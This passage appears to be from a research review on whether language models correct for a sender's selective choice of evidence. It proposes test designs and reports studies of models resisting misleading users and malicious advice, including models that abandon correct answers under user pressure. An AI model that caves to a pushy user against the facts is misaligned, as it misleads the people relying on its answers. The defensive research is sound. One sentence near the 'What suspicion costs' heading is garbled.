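None of these experiments isolates how well a model corrects for the sender's selection of facts. A decisive test would show a model the same true facts in several separate conversations and change only the stated rule the sender used to choose them. The researchers would then compare each answer with the exact posterior under that rule. No published study appears to have done this with language models.

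The simplest version of the test is Monty Fall, a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle described in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024). The host slips on a banana peel and accidentally opens a door, which happens not to hide the car. The contestant sees the same open door as in the usual puzzle, but switching wins half the time instead of two-thirds of the time. Both puzzles are probably in models' training data, so a new setting would be a better test.

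The drug trials would work well. Three favorable results out of ten support 93% if the sender drew them at random and 62% if the sender picked favorable ones on purpose. In log-odds, these are 2.54 and 0.48, so an ideal reader's answers differ by 2.06. A simple score for a model would be:

correction = (log-odds under random choice − log-odds under deliberate choice) / 2.06

A naive reader scores 0 and an ideal reader scores 1. A model that answers 93% and 80% makes 56% of the ideal correction. A model that answers 93% and 50% scores 1.23 because it overcorrects, ignoring evidence that still had some value.

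The test should also include a rule that makes the same facts more convincing. Suppose a critic of the drug must show three trials and always shows unfavorable ones first. If all three are favorable, the critic had no unfavorable trial to show, so all ten succeeded and the drug almost certainly works (99.98%). A model that discounts any evidence it is told was selected would lower its estimate here, when it should raise it.

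Experiments on people offer useful designs. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026), people guessed the size and position of a rectangle from clues given by a helpful provider, a random one, or one of two providers who could mislead but not lie. The researchers report limits in how well people reasoned about random and misleading clues. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), senders chose verifiable evidence from a larger pool, and the researchers measured the effect of selecting favorable items separately from the effect of concealing items.

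The experiment by Shao and colleagues provides most of the method for testing models, because every case had an exact answer. They also kept the wording the same across all versions of a case, so phrasing could not explain a difference in the answers. They varied how reports depended on one another, but not why the sender showed them. A test of selection would need the same control over wording, plus a version that only hints at the sender's selection rule, for example by naming the drug's manufacturer as the sender. Comparing a model's answers when the rule is stated and when it is only hinted at would show whether the model fails to infer the rule or fails to use it.

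### What suspicion costs

A model that believes nobody will resist every misleading message, but it will also reject good evidence. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) measured separately how well models resist misleading messages and how well they accept valid corrections. They took questions that a model consistently answered the same way, some correctly and some incorrectly. A simulated user then pressed for a different answer, which was right only if the model had been wrong. The user gave no reasons, so the model had to reconsider the question itself.

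The researchers used two quantities from signal detection theory. *Discrimination* measures how much more readily a model gives in to a user who is right, and *bias* measures its general reluctance to give in:

discrimination = z(share conceded when the user is right) − z(share conceded when the user is wrong)

bias = −½ × (the sum of the same two z values)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.84. Suppose a model gives in to 80% of users who are right and 50% of those who are wrong. After a warning, those shares fall to 50% and 20%. The model now resists wrong users much more often, but its discrimination is still 0.84. The warning changed only its bias, from −0.42 to +0.42.

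Of the seven models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro were best at distinguishing cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong, with scores between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time in both cases, which is too close to 100% for a reliable score.

When users cited a textbook, five of the seven models became more likely to give in, and four became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The cited books were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognized real textbooks could have used the citation to better judge who was right.

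Basta and colleagues then told three of the models to change an answer only if the change survived re-examination. When users claimed authority, this instruction reduced how often Llama gave in to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but also how often it gave in to right users, from 99% to 38%. Only Llama got better at telling right users from wrong ones, and part of that gain came from its rates starting so close to 100%. GPT-6 Luna gave in less often to both groups but got no better at telling them apart.

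Yielding in conversation did not predict harmful actions. In a customer-service task, five models never changed an account without the required verification, including Llama, which had abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure. The task gave the models a clear rule and a system message that settled whether it applied, which curated context seldom provides.

Robinson and colleagues found the same cost when they tried to protect models from bad advice. One remedy was a prompt warning that the advice could be helpful or manipulative. The other was a *vigilance harness*, a program that has the model choose an action without seeing the advice, rate the advised action separately, and then weigh the two. Adding their average changes to the average success rates gives approximately:

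| Protection | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

Without any advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. With the harness, they succeeded at close to that rate whether the adviser was helpful or malicious.

The harness weighs advice by comparing the adviser's estimated usefulness, which starts at 0.5, with the model's estimated ability to do the task alone, typically about 0.7. If the model gives one piece of advice a positive rating v, the adviser's estimated usefulness rises to 0.5 + 0.25v². This exceeds 0.7 only if v is above 0.89, but the average rating for helpful advice was 0.54. In a task with a single decision, such as choosing a listing, the harness would therefore reject much advice that the model had correctly rated as helpful.

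By these averages, the harness beats having no protection only if more than about 32% of advisers are malicious. Above about 39%, ignoring all advice would do better than the harness. Both thresholds are rough because they come from only 24 tasks. Following any advice with a positive rating would keep more of the help, but would risk accepting malicious advice that the model misjudges.
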